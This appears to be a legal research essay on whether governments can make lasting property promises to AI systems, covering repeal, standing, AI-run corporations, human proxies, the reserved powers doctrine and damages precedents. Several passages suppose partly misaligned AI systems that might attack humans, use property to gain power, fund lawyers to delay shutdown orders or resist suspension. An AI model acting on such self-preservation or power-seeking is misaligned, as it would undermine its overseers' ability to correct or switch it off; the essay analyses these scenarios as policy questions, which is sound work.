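According to Forethought, a research organisation, Salib and Goldstein call AI-specific taxes, such as a tax on computing power, misguided in a later paper, *Liberalism Forever*. They also favour giving the vote to AI systems that have values of their own, as an alternative to handing control to superintelligent systems. This goes further than *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which took no firm view on political rights.

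If AI systems could vote, they could defend their property, as retired Americans defend Social Security. In Levinson and Sachs's terms, giving them the vote would entrench the AI Property Act by changing who belongs to the political community. But Salib and Goldstein themselves warn that AI systems free to copy themselves could quickly outnumber humans. Human voters who expected AI systems to get the vote might repeal the Act while they still had enough votes to do so.

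## Whether an AI system can hold the promise and sue on it

If human voters repealed the 2027 AI Property Act before AI systems got the vote, the systems would have to rely on the courts. A lawsuit needs a claimant, meaning a human or organisation that the law allows to sue. A system that owes its legal status to the Act might lose that status in the repeal, and then nobody could enforce the state's promises to it.

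### A repeal that removes the claimant

Suppose the 2031 Act takes the registered system's $100 million and immediately ends every registration under the 2027 Act. The system then sues for just compensation. The government's lawyers can argue that a computer program has no more power to sue than a car, and ask the judge to dismiss the case. They may not need to discuss takings or contracts.

In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a US federal appeals court dismissed a suit over naval sonar that a lawyer had brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The court said that nothing in the Constitution stops Congress from letting animals sue, just as corporations and ships can, but that Congress had not done so in the statutes the lawyer relied on. By the same reasoning, a legislature could give AI systems the power to sue, and a later one could take it away.

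The system could reply that federal law generally treats a repealed statute as still in force for lawsuits over liabilities that arose under it. But clear words in the repealing Act can override this rule, as they can Britain's Interpretation Act.

The wording of the US Constitution gives the system a better argument. The Due Process Clause protects a "person", but the Takings Clause protects "private property" and the Contracts Clause protects "the Obligation of Contracts", and neither of the latter two specifies who the owner or contracting party must be. The system could argue that its bonds were private property until the repeal, and that a state cannot avoid paying for property by abolishing the owner's legal status. That seems right in principle, but no court has decided such a case, and somebody with the power to sue would still have to bring it. A bank that had lent money against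 the hardware could sue, but only for its own loss.

### The AI system as the holder

The simplest arrangement is for the system to hold the promise in its own name, as the AI Property Act provides. Several US states have moved in the opposite direction. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that an Idaho legislator warned her colleagues in 2022 about trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho then became the first state to ban legal personhood for AI.

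AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as states with bans. But Liebman explains that North Dakota legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a definition of "person" for reading the state's code. Tennessee's law looks similar. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, an amendment replaced the original bill with a statement that "person" in the state code does not include AI. A later legislature could probably get around a definition like this by naming AI systems as owners without calling them persons.

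Other proposals were at various stages by December 2026. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) listed several as pending in June. *HB 3546* (LegiList, 2026) tracks Oklahoma's bill. In November, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that Ohio would probably miss its December deadline for AI legislation. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) described a new Kentucky bill.

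| State | Measure | Effect or progress |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 statute | Forbids personhood for AI |
| North Dakota | 2023 statute | Defines "person" without an express ban |
| Utah | 2024 statute | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
| Tennessee | 2026 statute | Excludes AI from the word "person" in the state code |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026; last listed action on 21 April |
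| Ohio | HB 469 | Pending, with little time left in the session |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills | Listed as pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Bill | Announced in September 2026 |

Some newer bills would block what Salib and Goldstein propose. AI Frontiers reports that bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from owning property and holding corporate office, among other things.

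Legislators can repeal these bans on AI personhood at any time by an ordinary vote. The Regulatory Review therefore overstates the problem when it complains that the bans close the question permanently because none has a sunset clause (a date on which the law lapses unless legislators renew it). A sunset clause would force legislators to reconsider, but they can do so without one. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) lists "the Legislature" among the bodies that may not grant personhood to AI, apparently in an attempt to bind future legislators. A later law, such as a hypothetical Utah AI Property Act of 2027, could still override it.

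Courts might strike down Utah's ban sooner. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the statute is vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review reports that the challenge also concerns the separation of powers and was still pending in June 2026.

Without a federal AI Property Act, one state's ban on AI systems owning property could harm a system registered in another state. If the system kept $40 million of hardware in a Utah data centre and a thief stole it, Utah's courts could not recognise the system as the owner. A federal act would avoid this problem because federal statutes override conflicting state ones.

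Even a state that accepted AI owners would have to decide what to register as the owner. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer may retrain it every few months. If the developer replaced the registered system with a new version, the government could argue that the original promisee no longer existed. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, think persistent identity would be easier to certify in some robots, such as one that keeps all its memory in its own hardware and cannot be backed up.

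### A corporation run by AI systems

A corporation keeps its identity when its managers and employees change, so it could solve part of this problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, that AI systems would run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

The proposal is mainly about making AI agents accountable. It distinguishes "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates one AI agent from another. The A-corp is meant to provide thick identity through incentives. It would own the computing power and other resources that AI systems need for their goals, so the systems running it would want to share control only with systems that had the same goals. The result would be a coherent group that the law could deal with, and the threat of losing its assets in a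 lawsuit would influence its behavior.

This would also give the state's promise a stable holder. If the A-corp owned the $100 million, it would not matter much whether the system that earned the money had since been retrained. But systems with no interest in the one that did the work might end up controlling the A-corp.

Current law allows something close to an A-corp. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a natural person, so a human would have to sit on the board and could overrule the AI system. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted bans do not address whether AI systems may run a corporation. Utah's list of excluded entities includes plants, weather and astronomical objects but not companies.

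Idaho's law is less clear. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) says the ban does not revoke the status of any corporation or other entity that state law recognised before July 2022. An ordinary corporation should be safe, but an opponent could argue that this exception does not cover a new kind of entity designed for AI systems.

### Reservation clauses and property already acquired

The main threat to a corporation is that the legislature can reserve the power to end it. States followed Justice Story's suggestion in the Dartmouth College case and put reservation clauses in individual charters, then in their general corporation laws and constitutions. Anyone who formed a corporation therefore accepted the risk of later changes.

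Section 394 of Delaware's corporation law, for example, lets the state amend or repeal the law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly" and makes the law part of every corporation's charter. Under the section, a repeal does not remove remedies against a corporation or its officers for liabilities they have already incurred, but there is no matching protection for a corporation's own claims against others. If an A-corp owed money to a drug company, and the drug company owed the A-corp computing time, the section would expressly protect only the drug company's claim.

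Courts have stopped legislatures from using reservation clauses to confiscate property. In 1872 Massachusetts repealed the charter of the Marginal Freight Railway Company, which ran a line through the streets of Boston, and let a new company take over its tracks in return for compensation. A shareholder sued. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1881), the Supreme Court held that the reservation clause allowed the repeal, so the old company lost its corporate existence and its right to use the streets. But Justice Miller wrote that a repeal does not destroy property and contract rights that a corporation has already acquired, unless they depend on its charter powers, and that courts can protect the shareholders' interest in them.

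The Court took a similar view of Congress in the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879). Congress had reserved the power to amend the Union Pacific railway's charter, and it later made the company set aside part of its earnings to pay its debts. The Court upheld this requirement six to three. But Chief Justice Morrison Waite said that Congress could not take back the land it had granted to the railway without paying for it.

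Tax promises have held up less well. South Carolina exempted a railway company from tax in 1855, but an earlier general law let the legislature amend new charters. When the state later taxed the company, the Supreme Court allowed it in *Tomlinson v. Jessup* (1872). An A-corp should therefore get any tax promise in a separate signed contract, because a reservation clause would let the legislature delete the promise from its charter.

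Under *Greenwood*, the legislature of 2031 could dissolve the A-corp, but a reservation clause would not entitle the state to keep the $100 million. Delaware lets a dissolved corporation sue for three years while it settles its affairs, so there would still be a claimant if legislators left that rule alone. The remaining question is who would get the money.

By Justice Miller's reasoning, the A-corp's bonds and hardware would go to its shareholders. If those shareholders were human, the AI system would depend on their generosity. The system could not own the shares itself unless the law recognised it as a person, and the 2031 Act would have ended that recognition. If other A-corps owned the shares, the repeal could dissolve those A-corps as well.

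An A-corp without shareholders might fare worse. In 1887, during its campaign against polygamy, Congress dissolved the corporation of the Mormon church in the Utah Territory and began proceedings to seize much of its property. The Supreme Court upheld this six to three in 1890. Justice Joseph Bradley accepted that a dissolved business corporation's property belongs to its shareholders once its debts are paid. The church had no shareholders, so he held that the government could put the property to other charitable uses. In 1893 and 1896, after the church had officially given up polygamy, Congress returned what was left.

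The decision rested partly on Congress's wide powers over territories, and the church held its property as a charity, which an A-corp might not. The precedent is still uncomfortable, because an A-corp that existed only to serve an AI system's goals would also have no human shareholders to claim its assets. The drafters could reduce the danger by naming a human or a foundation to receive the property if the A-corp ended.

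### A human or a foundation as the holder

A human could also hold the promise from the beginning, so that it never depended on any statute about AI. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes such a scheme for AI companies rather than governments, and credits the core idea to the law professor Gabriel Weil. A company wants an AI system to do safe and useful work for a few years, and offers to pay it later. The system cannot sign a contract, so the company signs separate contracts with several humans whom the system trusts.

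Each of these humans agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company. In return, the company agrees to pay the human if the system behaves well and would spend the money acceptably. Because the human gives the recommendation in exchange for the payment, the law treats the agreement as a contract rather than a promise of a gift. The human then promises to spend the money as the system asks, though no court would enforce that promise. But if the company refused to pay, the human could sue it and spend the proceeds on the system's behalf.

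The scheme could work for a government promise too. Suppose a retired judge delivers the flood-warning network to the state in her own name, and the state promises her that it will not take or specially tax the $100 million in bonds she holds for the AI system. Repealing the AI Property Act would not affect her title, because she never relied on the Act. If the state took the bonds, it would be taking them from a human with a signed contract, who could sue under the Contracts Clause and the Takings Clause and vote against the government responsible.

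The AI system would have to trust her a lot. She might spend the money on herself, and even an honest owner can die, divorce or go bankrupt. Nardo suggests spreading the risk across several people in different countries. In the discussion below the proposal, Nardo adds that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises rather than from legal or cryptographic devices.

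A private trust would not normally solve this problem. A trustee has a legal duty to use property for someone else's benefit, but the beneficiary normally has to be able to enforce that duty, and an AI system without legal status could not. An English judge said in 1804 that "there must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance".

Many American states make an exception for pets and let a court appoint a human to enforce the trust. The property developer Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble, and in 2008 a New York judge cut this to $2 million because the dog did not need the rest. A legislature could create similar trusts for AI systems, but it would be wise not to let judges decide how much is enough. Otherwise, a court could limit a system that earned $100 million to the cost of its electricity.

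In a reply to Nardo, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI systems' interests. The systems would then mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the company. Unlike a person, a foundation doesn't die or divorce. Shlegeris accepted that it might be hard to bind the trustees legally, and thought the foundation would need to choose people who cared about its mission. A foundation is usually a corporation or a trust, so a legislature can change the law that governs it.

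Another commenter suggested separating two jobs that Nardo gives to one person. An escrow agent, who holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions, would keep the payment, and the trusted humans would only decide whether the AI system had earned it. That would reduce their temptation to steal it. The company or government would have to hand over the money at the start, but this would help an AI system if the promise might be repealed, because the next legislature could not simply refuse to pay.

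Other replies raised problems that a better choice of trustee would not fix. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, asked what would stop the company from bankrupting the trusted human or quietly settling with them. She suggested trustees who would lose their own assets if they betrayed either side. Mikhail Samin pointed out that an AI system might be unable to tell whether the contract existed, since a company that controls everything the system sees could show it a forgery. Nardo admitted having no clever solution, but thought that a system with free access to the internet would be harder to fool. A company would find it harder to fake a government's promise written into a statute that newspapers and courts had discussed for years.

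A hostile legislature could also target the proxies. California's ban on Japanese immigrants owning farmland led many parents to buy land in the names of their American-born children. Kajiro Oyama bought the first plot for his son Fred in 1934, when Fred was six. Ten years later the state tried to take the land, claiming that the father was the real owner. In *Oyama v. California* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the family because California had discriminated against Fred, a citizen. Most of the justices in the majority thought the whole ban was unconstitutional, but the Court did not decide that question.

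The Oyamas kept their land because Fred had rights of his own. The retired judge could also rely on her own rights if the state confiscated the $100 million. But she would find it much harder to challenge a law that only barred humans from managing property on an AI system's instructions. She might keep the money but have no lawful way to use it as the system instructed.

### Recognition as a natural person

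Alexander and Simon think the law already contains a status that legislatures cannot cancel. They distinguish corporate persons, which states create and can dissolve at their discretion, from natural persons, such as humans, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke. A birth certificate records that a natural person exists but does not create one. If some future AI systems were natural persons, they argue, the state would likewise be recognising their personhood rather than creating it.

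They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would. Their possible criteria include reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness, a strong inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. They leave lawmakers to decide the final list and the procedure for applying it.

That makes the status much less secure in practice. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that a state can block people's access to their rights by refusing or withdrawing legal recognition, though they insist this does not end anyone's personhood. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans whose ancestors had been enslaved could not be citizens, and so could not sue in federal court as citizens. Scott lost his case even though he was a natural person. A constitutional amendment corrected the rule in 1868, ten years after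 he died.

Legislatures also disagree about who counts as a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that Idaho and Utah both deny personhood to AI systems but have statutes that suggest embryos are people. Liebman criticises judges for repeatedly saying that legislatures should decide whether nonhumans can be legal persons. Even if a statute calls an AI system a natural person, the next legislature can repeal that statute.

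A court could give the system stronger protection by ruling that it is a "person" under the Constitution, because Congress could not overturn that ruling by ordinary statute. The court could still overrule itself later, as the Supreme Court did in 2022 when it ended the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised 49 years earlier. Judges are also unlikely to rule this way while even advocates of AI personhood think today's language models fall short.

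Recognition would settle who could sue, but it would not stop a legislature from taking the $100 million. Alexander and Simon rank property rights below fundamental rights, and legislatures take property from humans too. Burmah Oil was a company, but Joseph Authorson was a natural person, and Canada's Parliament still cancelled his claim to interest.

Salib and Goldstein want to trade with partly misaligned AI systems, because those are the ones that might otherwise attack. But such a system could fail the moral criteria if they required a strong inclination to act morally, and it would then have to hold its property through a corporation or a human.

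## Whether a legislature can promise away its power to protect the public

Suppose a corporation or a trusted human holds the AI system's property and goes to court when the legislature of 2031 takes it. The state can answer that the legislature of 2027 had no power to promise to leave the property alone. Under the reserved powers doctrine, an American legislature cannot contract away certain essential powers, and the Contracts Clause does not protect a promise to give one up. These powers include eminent domain, which lets a state take property for public use if it pays, and the police power over public health and safety.

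### A toll bridge and a lottery

In 1795 Vermont gave a company the right to run a toll bridge near Brattleboro for a hundred years. County officials used an 1839 law to take the bridge for a public road, and the shareholders received $4,000. The company hired Daniel Webster, who had won the Dartmouth College case. Encyclopedia.com's *West River Bridge Company v. Dix* recounts his argument that eminent domain had no place in a republic.

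Webster lost *West River Bridge Company v. Dix* (1848). The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the charter was a contract with the state, but held that a state can take a charter for public use just as it can take other private property. The hundred-year promise therefore entitled the company to payment, but not to keep its bridge. Congress also has to pay for what it takes. In 1893 the Court held that when Congress took a lock and dam from the Monongahela Navigation Company, it owed the company for its right to collect tolls as well as for the structures.

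Mississippi banned a lottery it had chartered, and the owners got nothing. In 1867 the state gave a 25-year charter to the Mississippi Agricultural, Educational, and Manufacturing Aid Society, which, despite its name, existed to run a lottery. The society paid $5,000 at the start for the use of a university, and agreed to pay $1,000 a year plus half a percent of its ticket receipts. In 1869 voters ratified a constitution that banned all lotteries, including any the state had already authorised. The society kept selling tickets, and in 1874 the attorney general sued to stop it, though the state conceded that the society had obeyed every term of its charter.

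The society had some reason for confidence. Shortly before, a federal judge had refused to let Louisiana repeal a lottery company's rights merely because the public had come to think lotteries immoral, as Oxford University Press' *Louisiana State Lottery Co. v. Fitzpatrick* describes. But in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), Chief Justice Waite wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals."

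Waite reasoned that the people entrust officials with the power to govern. Officials can use that power as they think best while in office, but they cannot sell their successors' discretion. The society had therefore bought only a licence, which the state could withdraw "whether it be paid for or not". The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in a later Kentucky case that a lottery grant is not a contract in the constitutional sense.

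Waite had to reconcile this with earlier decisions that enforced promises about taxes, such as *New Jersey v. Wilson*. He wrote that taxation pays for government but is not itself part of governing, so a state can bargain away some of its taxing power. In his view the Constitution protects contracts about property rights but not contracts about governmental rights. He admitted that the two are not always easy to tell apart.

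It has since become harder. Serkin (2011) explains in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* that nineteenth-century judges understood the police power fairly narrowly, whereas twentieth-century judges extended it to a broad conception of public welfare. A state that could reclaim all of that power could break nearly any contract. This may be why courts now rely more on whether breaking a contract is reasonable and necessary.

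British judges have made a similar distinction for promises that ministers make without an Act of Parliament. In 1918 British officials assured the Swedish owners of a ship called the *Amphitrite* that it could leave Britain if it brought mostly approved goods. The officials then refused to let it leave. In 1921 a judge rejected the owners' claim for damages, because the government could not give up its freedom to act on matters that concern the welfare of the state. He thought the government could still bind itself by a commercial contract.

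### Minnesota's mortgage moratorium

The leading case on emergencies arose from a foreclosure in Minneapolis. John and Rosella Blaisdell fell behind on their mortgage, and in May 1932 their lender foreclosed and bought the house for about $3,700. State law gave them a year to redeem it by paying what they owed. In April 1933, as foreclosures spread across the state, Minnesota let judges extend this period. A judge gave the Blaisdells until May 1935 if they paid the lender $40 a month.

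The lender argued that the law impaired its contract. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Home Building & Loan Assn. v. Blaisdell* (1934), Chief Justice Hughes and four other justices upheld the law. Hughes wrote that an emergency may give a state the occasion to use a power it already has, but does not create a new one. If the state has the power all along, a promise made in normal times cannot remove it. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Home Building and Loan v. Blaisdell (1934)* (2006) summarises the ruling less carefully, as letting governments do things in an emergency that they cannot normally do.

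Hughes relied on five features of the Minnesota law. The right-hand column below applies each to the computing hardware in the running example.

| What Hughes relied on | Minnesota in 1933 | What a court might look for in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| A real emergency | Mass foreclosures in the Depression | Evidence that systems like this one had become dangerous |
| A public purpose | Protecting society in general, without favouring particular people | Removing the danger, without raising money for the state |
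| A remedy that fits the emergency | More time to redeem, with the debt left intact | Switching the hardware off, if that would be enough |
| Reasonable conditions | Owners paid a fair rent | Payment for the time the state keeps the hardware |
| A time limit | About two years | A date for review or return |

The four dissenters made a strong historical argument that the framers wrote the Contracts Clause largely because states had been rescuing debtors in hard times, so hard times could hardly excuse a state from obeying it. The Court did apply the majority's conditions later in 1934, when it unanimously struck down an Arkansas law that put life insurance money out of creditors' reach, because the law had no time limit or conditions.

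The Blaisdells' mortgage was a private contract. Under *U.S. Trust*, courts should examine a state's reasons for breaking its own signed agreement with an AI system more closely than they examined the state's reasons in the Blaisdells' case.

### Why the bonds are safer than the hardware

Suppose a state signs a promise to leave an AI system's property alone until 2047, then breaks it in 2031. It takes the system's hardware and the state bonds the system owns, and says it acted for public safety.

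This is hard to believe about the bonds, since a bond cannot run a program or attack a power station, and cancelling them saves the state $60 million. The state's promise to repay is financial, like the one in *U.S. Trust*, so it is protected under the line Waite drew. Eminent domain would not help the state either. It would have to pay about $60 million in cash for $60 million of its own debt, which amounts to repaying the loan early.

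The state could reply that money can buy weapons or upgrades, as Salib and Goldstein accept. But it could ban those purchases instead, and the reserved powers doctrine would very likely allow the ban whatever the 2027 agreement said. The system's title to the bonds is therefore fairly secure, but the state could still limit what the system buys with the proceeds.

The hardware is different because the system may be running on it. A promise never to interfere with the hardware would then also be a promise never to switch the system off, even if it starts breaking into hospital networks. *Stone* suggests that no legislature can make such a promise, and that the system could not demand compensation if it were ordered to shut down.

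A shutdown order is very different from a seizure. If the state moves the machines to its own data centre and uses them for tax records, it has removed a danger but also gained $40 million of equipment. *West River Bridge* would then be the closer precedent, and the state should pay. A judge would also ask whether the law covered dangerous hardware in general. If a company could run the same model on identical chips, the state would have to explain why it treated an AI owner differently. It might have a good reason, such as the company employing someone who can turn the machines off.

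Decisions about private contracts suggest what else would matter. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Structural Steel Co. v. Spannaus* (1978), Minnesota lost partly because its pension law reached only a narrow group of employers, in a field the state had never regulated, and gave them no time to adjust. Kansas won a 1983 case over natural gas price limits that were temporary and applied to an industry whose prices had long been regulated. A state that wanted to remain free to add restrictions could therefore begin regulating AI safety in 2027, on the day it granted the property rights, so that later restrictions would be less of a surprise.

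Even a temporary shutdown could be expensive. The Blaisdells' lender waited two years but kept its claim on a house. If computing hardware lost 30 percent of its value each year, $40 million worth would fall to $19.6 million after two years in storage. A court that followed *Blaisdell* closely would want the state to pay something for the delay.

Judges might not follow it that closely. Waite said that legislatures have the widest discretion in matters of public health and morals, and few judges would feel confident overruling a legislature about the risks of an advanced AI system. After a frightening attack, most would probably accept even thin evidence about the hardware, though they would have less reason to accept it about the bonds.

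### The case against binding later voters

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world but may not restrict its successors' use of it. He calculated from tables of life expectancy that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no law, constitution or public debt should last longer than that. He thought the power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions and private interests could block repeal even when most people wanted it.

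Madison replied that some debts pay for things later generations enjoy, such as the independence Americans had borrowed money to win. He also feared that if laws expired on a fixed date, property would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over it.

By Jefferson's arithmetic, a promise made in 2027 should end in 2046, so an agreement that runs until 2047 is only a year too long. His argument is weak against holding the state to its promise in 2031, because most voters then will be the same people who could vote in 2027 rather than a new generation, even if they have changed their minds.

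Serkin raises the more practical concern that governments, especially American local ones, get around the ban on unrepealable statutes by signing long contracts, selling property and borrowing. Officials can enjoy the benefits at once and leave the costs to their successors. Serkin distinguishes between promises that are bad deals from the start and promises that go wrong later because circumstances or voters' preferences change. An agreement with an AI system could easily go wrong in any of these ways. Officials in 2027 would have a flood-warning network to show voters, but nobody would yet know what burdens the promise might impose in 2040.

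Serkin would leave some of these promises enforceable. He sees eminent domain as the main way for a later government to buy back control, and thinks the government should sometimes pay less than full compensation. He also compares long-term public promises to wills. The law limits how long a dead person can control property, partly because the restrictions fit the world less well as time passes. By that reasoning, a state should find it easier to escape the 2027 agreement in 2045 than in 2031.

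Some prominent figures oppose any AI rights on safety grounds. In January 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that demanding rights for AI systems is a huge mistake. That month the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke on a Davos panel whose message was that granting robots rights and then building superintelligence would be the dumbest thing humans had ever done. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, published a warning about "model welfare" in September. Alexander and Simon report that all four worry that rights would stop humans from switching off a dangerous system.

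American law partly answers them. Under *Stone*, a state could still order an AI system to shut down for public safety, whatever it had promised the system. The more serious, practical worry is that a system with $100 million can hire excellent lawyers, and a judge might suspend a shutdown order for weeks while both sides prepare their evidence. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite after an attack, but this does not meet the objection, because an off-switch is most useful before the attack.

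### The case for promises that last

The usual argument for letting governments bind themselves is that they get better deals when people trust their promises. Serkin describes a company that spent $65 million cleaning up an old industrial site in Beverly, Massachusetts, partly in return for ten years of reduced taxes. If the next mayor could have cancelled the tax break, the company would have wanted more money or stayed away.

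Salib and Goldstein base their argument on the losses from conflict. Suppose a war between humans and AI systems would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would then get 40 percent on average by fighting, so both would do better by splitting everything equally. But they will agree to the split only if each believes the other will keep to it.

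The example also shows the limits of human promises. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose to 75 percent, war would be worth 60 percent of the resources to them, and an equal split would no longer satisfy them. Humans could keep every promise and still be attacked. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger. They think rights matter mainly for systems of moderate power, because weaker ones pose little threat and vastly stronger ones would have nothing to gain from trade. The worst outcome they consider is a moderately powerful system using its new property to become vastly stronger.

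### Rights that depend on duties

Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems keep their rights only while they obey certain rules. Besides the limits on self-improvement, weapons and political spending, they suggest banning the systems from getting better at specific tasks that humans still do best, so that the systems keep a reason to hire people. The law might also require systems to log how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights.

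These rules work only if AI systems have property rights. A system that owns nothing and already expects humans to delete it has no reason to fear a fine. Once it has $100 million, a court can take $1 million for a small violation or bar it from certain kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose the right to practise. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. The penalties would often look severe, and they accept that excessive ones could discourage useful trade.

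The conditions make the rights safer to grant but also easier to take away. Repealing the AI Property Act would attract attention and might require compensation. A hostile legislature could instead require AI systems to log every calculation, make forfeiture the penalty for any gap in the records, and describe the resulting forfeitures as law enforcement.

The 2027 agreement could prevent this by fixing the list of duties, but under *Stone* a state cannot promise never to pass a new safety rule, and it would be foolish to do so even if it could. The agreement could more safely limit the penalties. For example, it might let the state take property only after a hearing and only in proportion to the violation. The system would still have to trust later judges to tell a real safety rule from an excuse.

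Salib and Goldstein also suggest that humans could keep a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Doing so would hurt AI systems much more than people, so the threat would make an AI attack less attractive. But the threat depends on humans being able to deprive the systems of computing power, which would give a system that wanted secure hardware reason to worry.

### Rights with an off-switch

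Alexander and Simon think a future AI system could have the fundamental rights of a natural person and still have a mandatory off-switch. They distinguish switching a system off from deleting it, because if the operator saves its weights and current state, it can later resume where it stopped. They argue that switching it off restricts its liberty, as quarantine does for a human, but leaves its right to continued existence intact. As evidence that preservation is affordable, they cite Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

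In their scheme, a trusted AI that is not a person watches for signs of danger and can suspend a system immediately. A board of humans and AI persons then decides whether to restart it. The suspended system cannot attend the hearing, so a representative it chose in advance speaks for it. The government must justify the suspension again at regular intervals, perhaps by showing that no new technique could make the system safe.

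This answers much of the objection from Bengio and the others, because the system is switched off before any legal argument begins. It may also make a system less likely to resist, since it would lose less from a pause that it expects to end than from deletion. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that some danger would remain after a restart. Their scheme may also leave out the partly misaligned systems that Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

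Under the scheme, a system loses the assurance that it can keep working and trading, and instead gets a promise that it will be switched back on. That promise is unusually hard to rely on because a suspended system cannot notice a missed review or offer anyone a new bargain. Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. They would also allow retraining as treatment in some cases, so a system might return without the goals it had earned its money to pursue.

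While the system was off, its $60 million in bonds would earn $2.4 million a year at 4 percent interest. That could pay for storage and the representative's work, but the hardware would steadily lose value. After 15 years, the system might restart with more money but no machines worth running. A government that wanted to avoid this expense and argument could leave the AI Property Act in force and keep postponing the restart, and only the representative could complain.

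## Whether money can replace the promised right

A government that takes an AI system's property and loses in court will usually have to pay for it but will seldom have to return it. The best evidence of what such a victory is worth comes from savings and loan companies, or thrifts. After three thrifts won in *Winstar* in 1996, courts had to work out what the government owed them and more than 100 others with similar claims.

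### What the thrifts claimed and what they got

After Congress broke their contracts in August 1989, thrifts and their investors filed 122 suits and sought $30 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2011 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2010). Murphy's report for Congress, *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand* (2001), found that only 15 cases had ended by July 2001. Judges had dismissed nine, and the parties had settled six.

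The government argued that more than 20 suits had missed a six-year filing deadline, according to the Federalist Society's *New Chapter Opens in Goodwill Litigation*. In December 1997 a judge rejected the defences it had raised in many of the cases and criticised its arguments as weak. Two months later the government was still contesting about 40 other suits, according to the Federalist Society's *Recent Developments in Goodwill Litigation* (1998). It had some justification, because each thrift had negotiated its own deal and no single ruling could settle all the suits.

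By February 2010, 12 suits were still open. The last active one ended in December 2015, 26 years after the breach. Jones Day's *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015) identifies Anchor Savings Bank as the winner, with damages of $419.6 million. The government paid $513.6 million in all, apparently because it also covered tax on the award.

That figure comes from the accounts of the FDIC, which insures bank deposits and manages the fund that paid the thrifts. By the end of 2015, the fund had received $2.3 billion from the Treasury for these cases, less than 8 cents for every dollar claimed. The ratio makes the thrifts' results look worse than they were, since claimants choose how much to ask for and some had weak cases. But their lawyers had expected far more. Citron (2001), in *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis*, reported that some put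 the possible cost to the government at $30 billion to $50 billion.

The defence was expensive too. The Justice Department received $152.5 million for work on these cases between 2003 and 2009, according to its budget. In 2003, the FDIC recorded $35.3 million in litigation expenses and only $30,000 in settlements and judgments.

### Glendale's $909 million award

Glendale Federal's case was the first to reach a trial on damages, in February 1997. The court had set aside a month, but the trial took more than 150 days over 14 months and filled 20,000 pages of transcript. In April 1999 the judge awarded Glendale $909 million. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit threw out the award in *Glendale Federal Bank, FSB v. United States* (2001), and Glendale eventually received less than half of it.

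The two courts disagreed about what damages should measure. Contract law has three main answers, and Glendale tried them all.

| Measure | What it pays for | Award in 1999 | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation damages | What the bank would have gained if the government had kept its promise | Nothing | Nothing |
| Restitution | The benefit the bank gave the government | $528 million | Nothing |
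| Reliance damages | What the bank lost because it trusted the promise | $381 million | $381 million |

Expectation damages are the usual remedy for a broken contract. Glendale said the new capital rules had forced it to shrink from $25.6 billion in assets to $14.4 billion, and it claimed the profits it would have earned on the difference. But its officers had given two conflicting sworn accounts of what they would have done with the extra assets, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The government called this fraud. The trial judge attributed the conflict to hindsight, but he still found the lost profits too speculative to award.

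He turned to restitution. In his view, Glendale had relieved the government of the Florida thrift's shortfall, which he put at $798 million. He subtracted $288 million for the benefits Glendale had received, mostly its profit from selling the Florida business in 1994. He then added $18 million that Glendale had paid the government under another term of the contract.

The Federal Circuit rejected this calculation because nobody ever had to cover the shortfall. Interest rates fell after the merger and the thrift recovered. If rates had stayed high and both companies had failed, the government would have had to pay the depositors anyway. The judges thought the government's actual gain was time, and that Glendale had not proved what that time was worth.

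That left reliance damages. Glendale had fallen below the capital requirements in 1992 and then had to pay more to attract deposits and loans. Most of the $381 million compensated it for those higher costs. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in August 2004, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The judges were probably right that the shortfall was a poor measure of Glendale's loss. Still, the government had gained time in a crisis and paid only for the damage it later caused.

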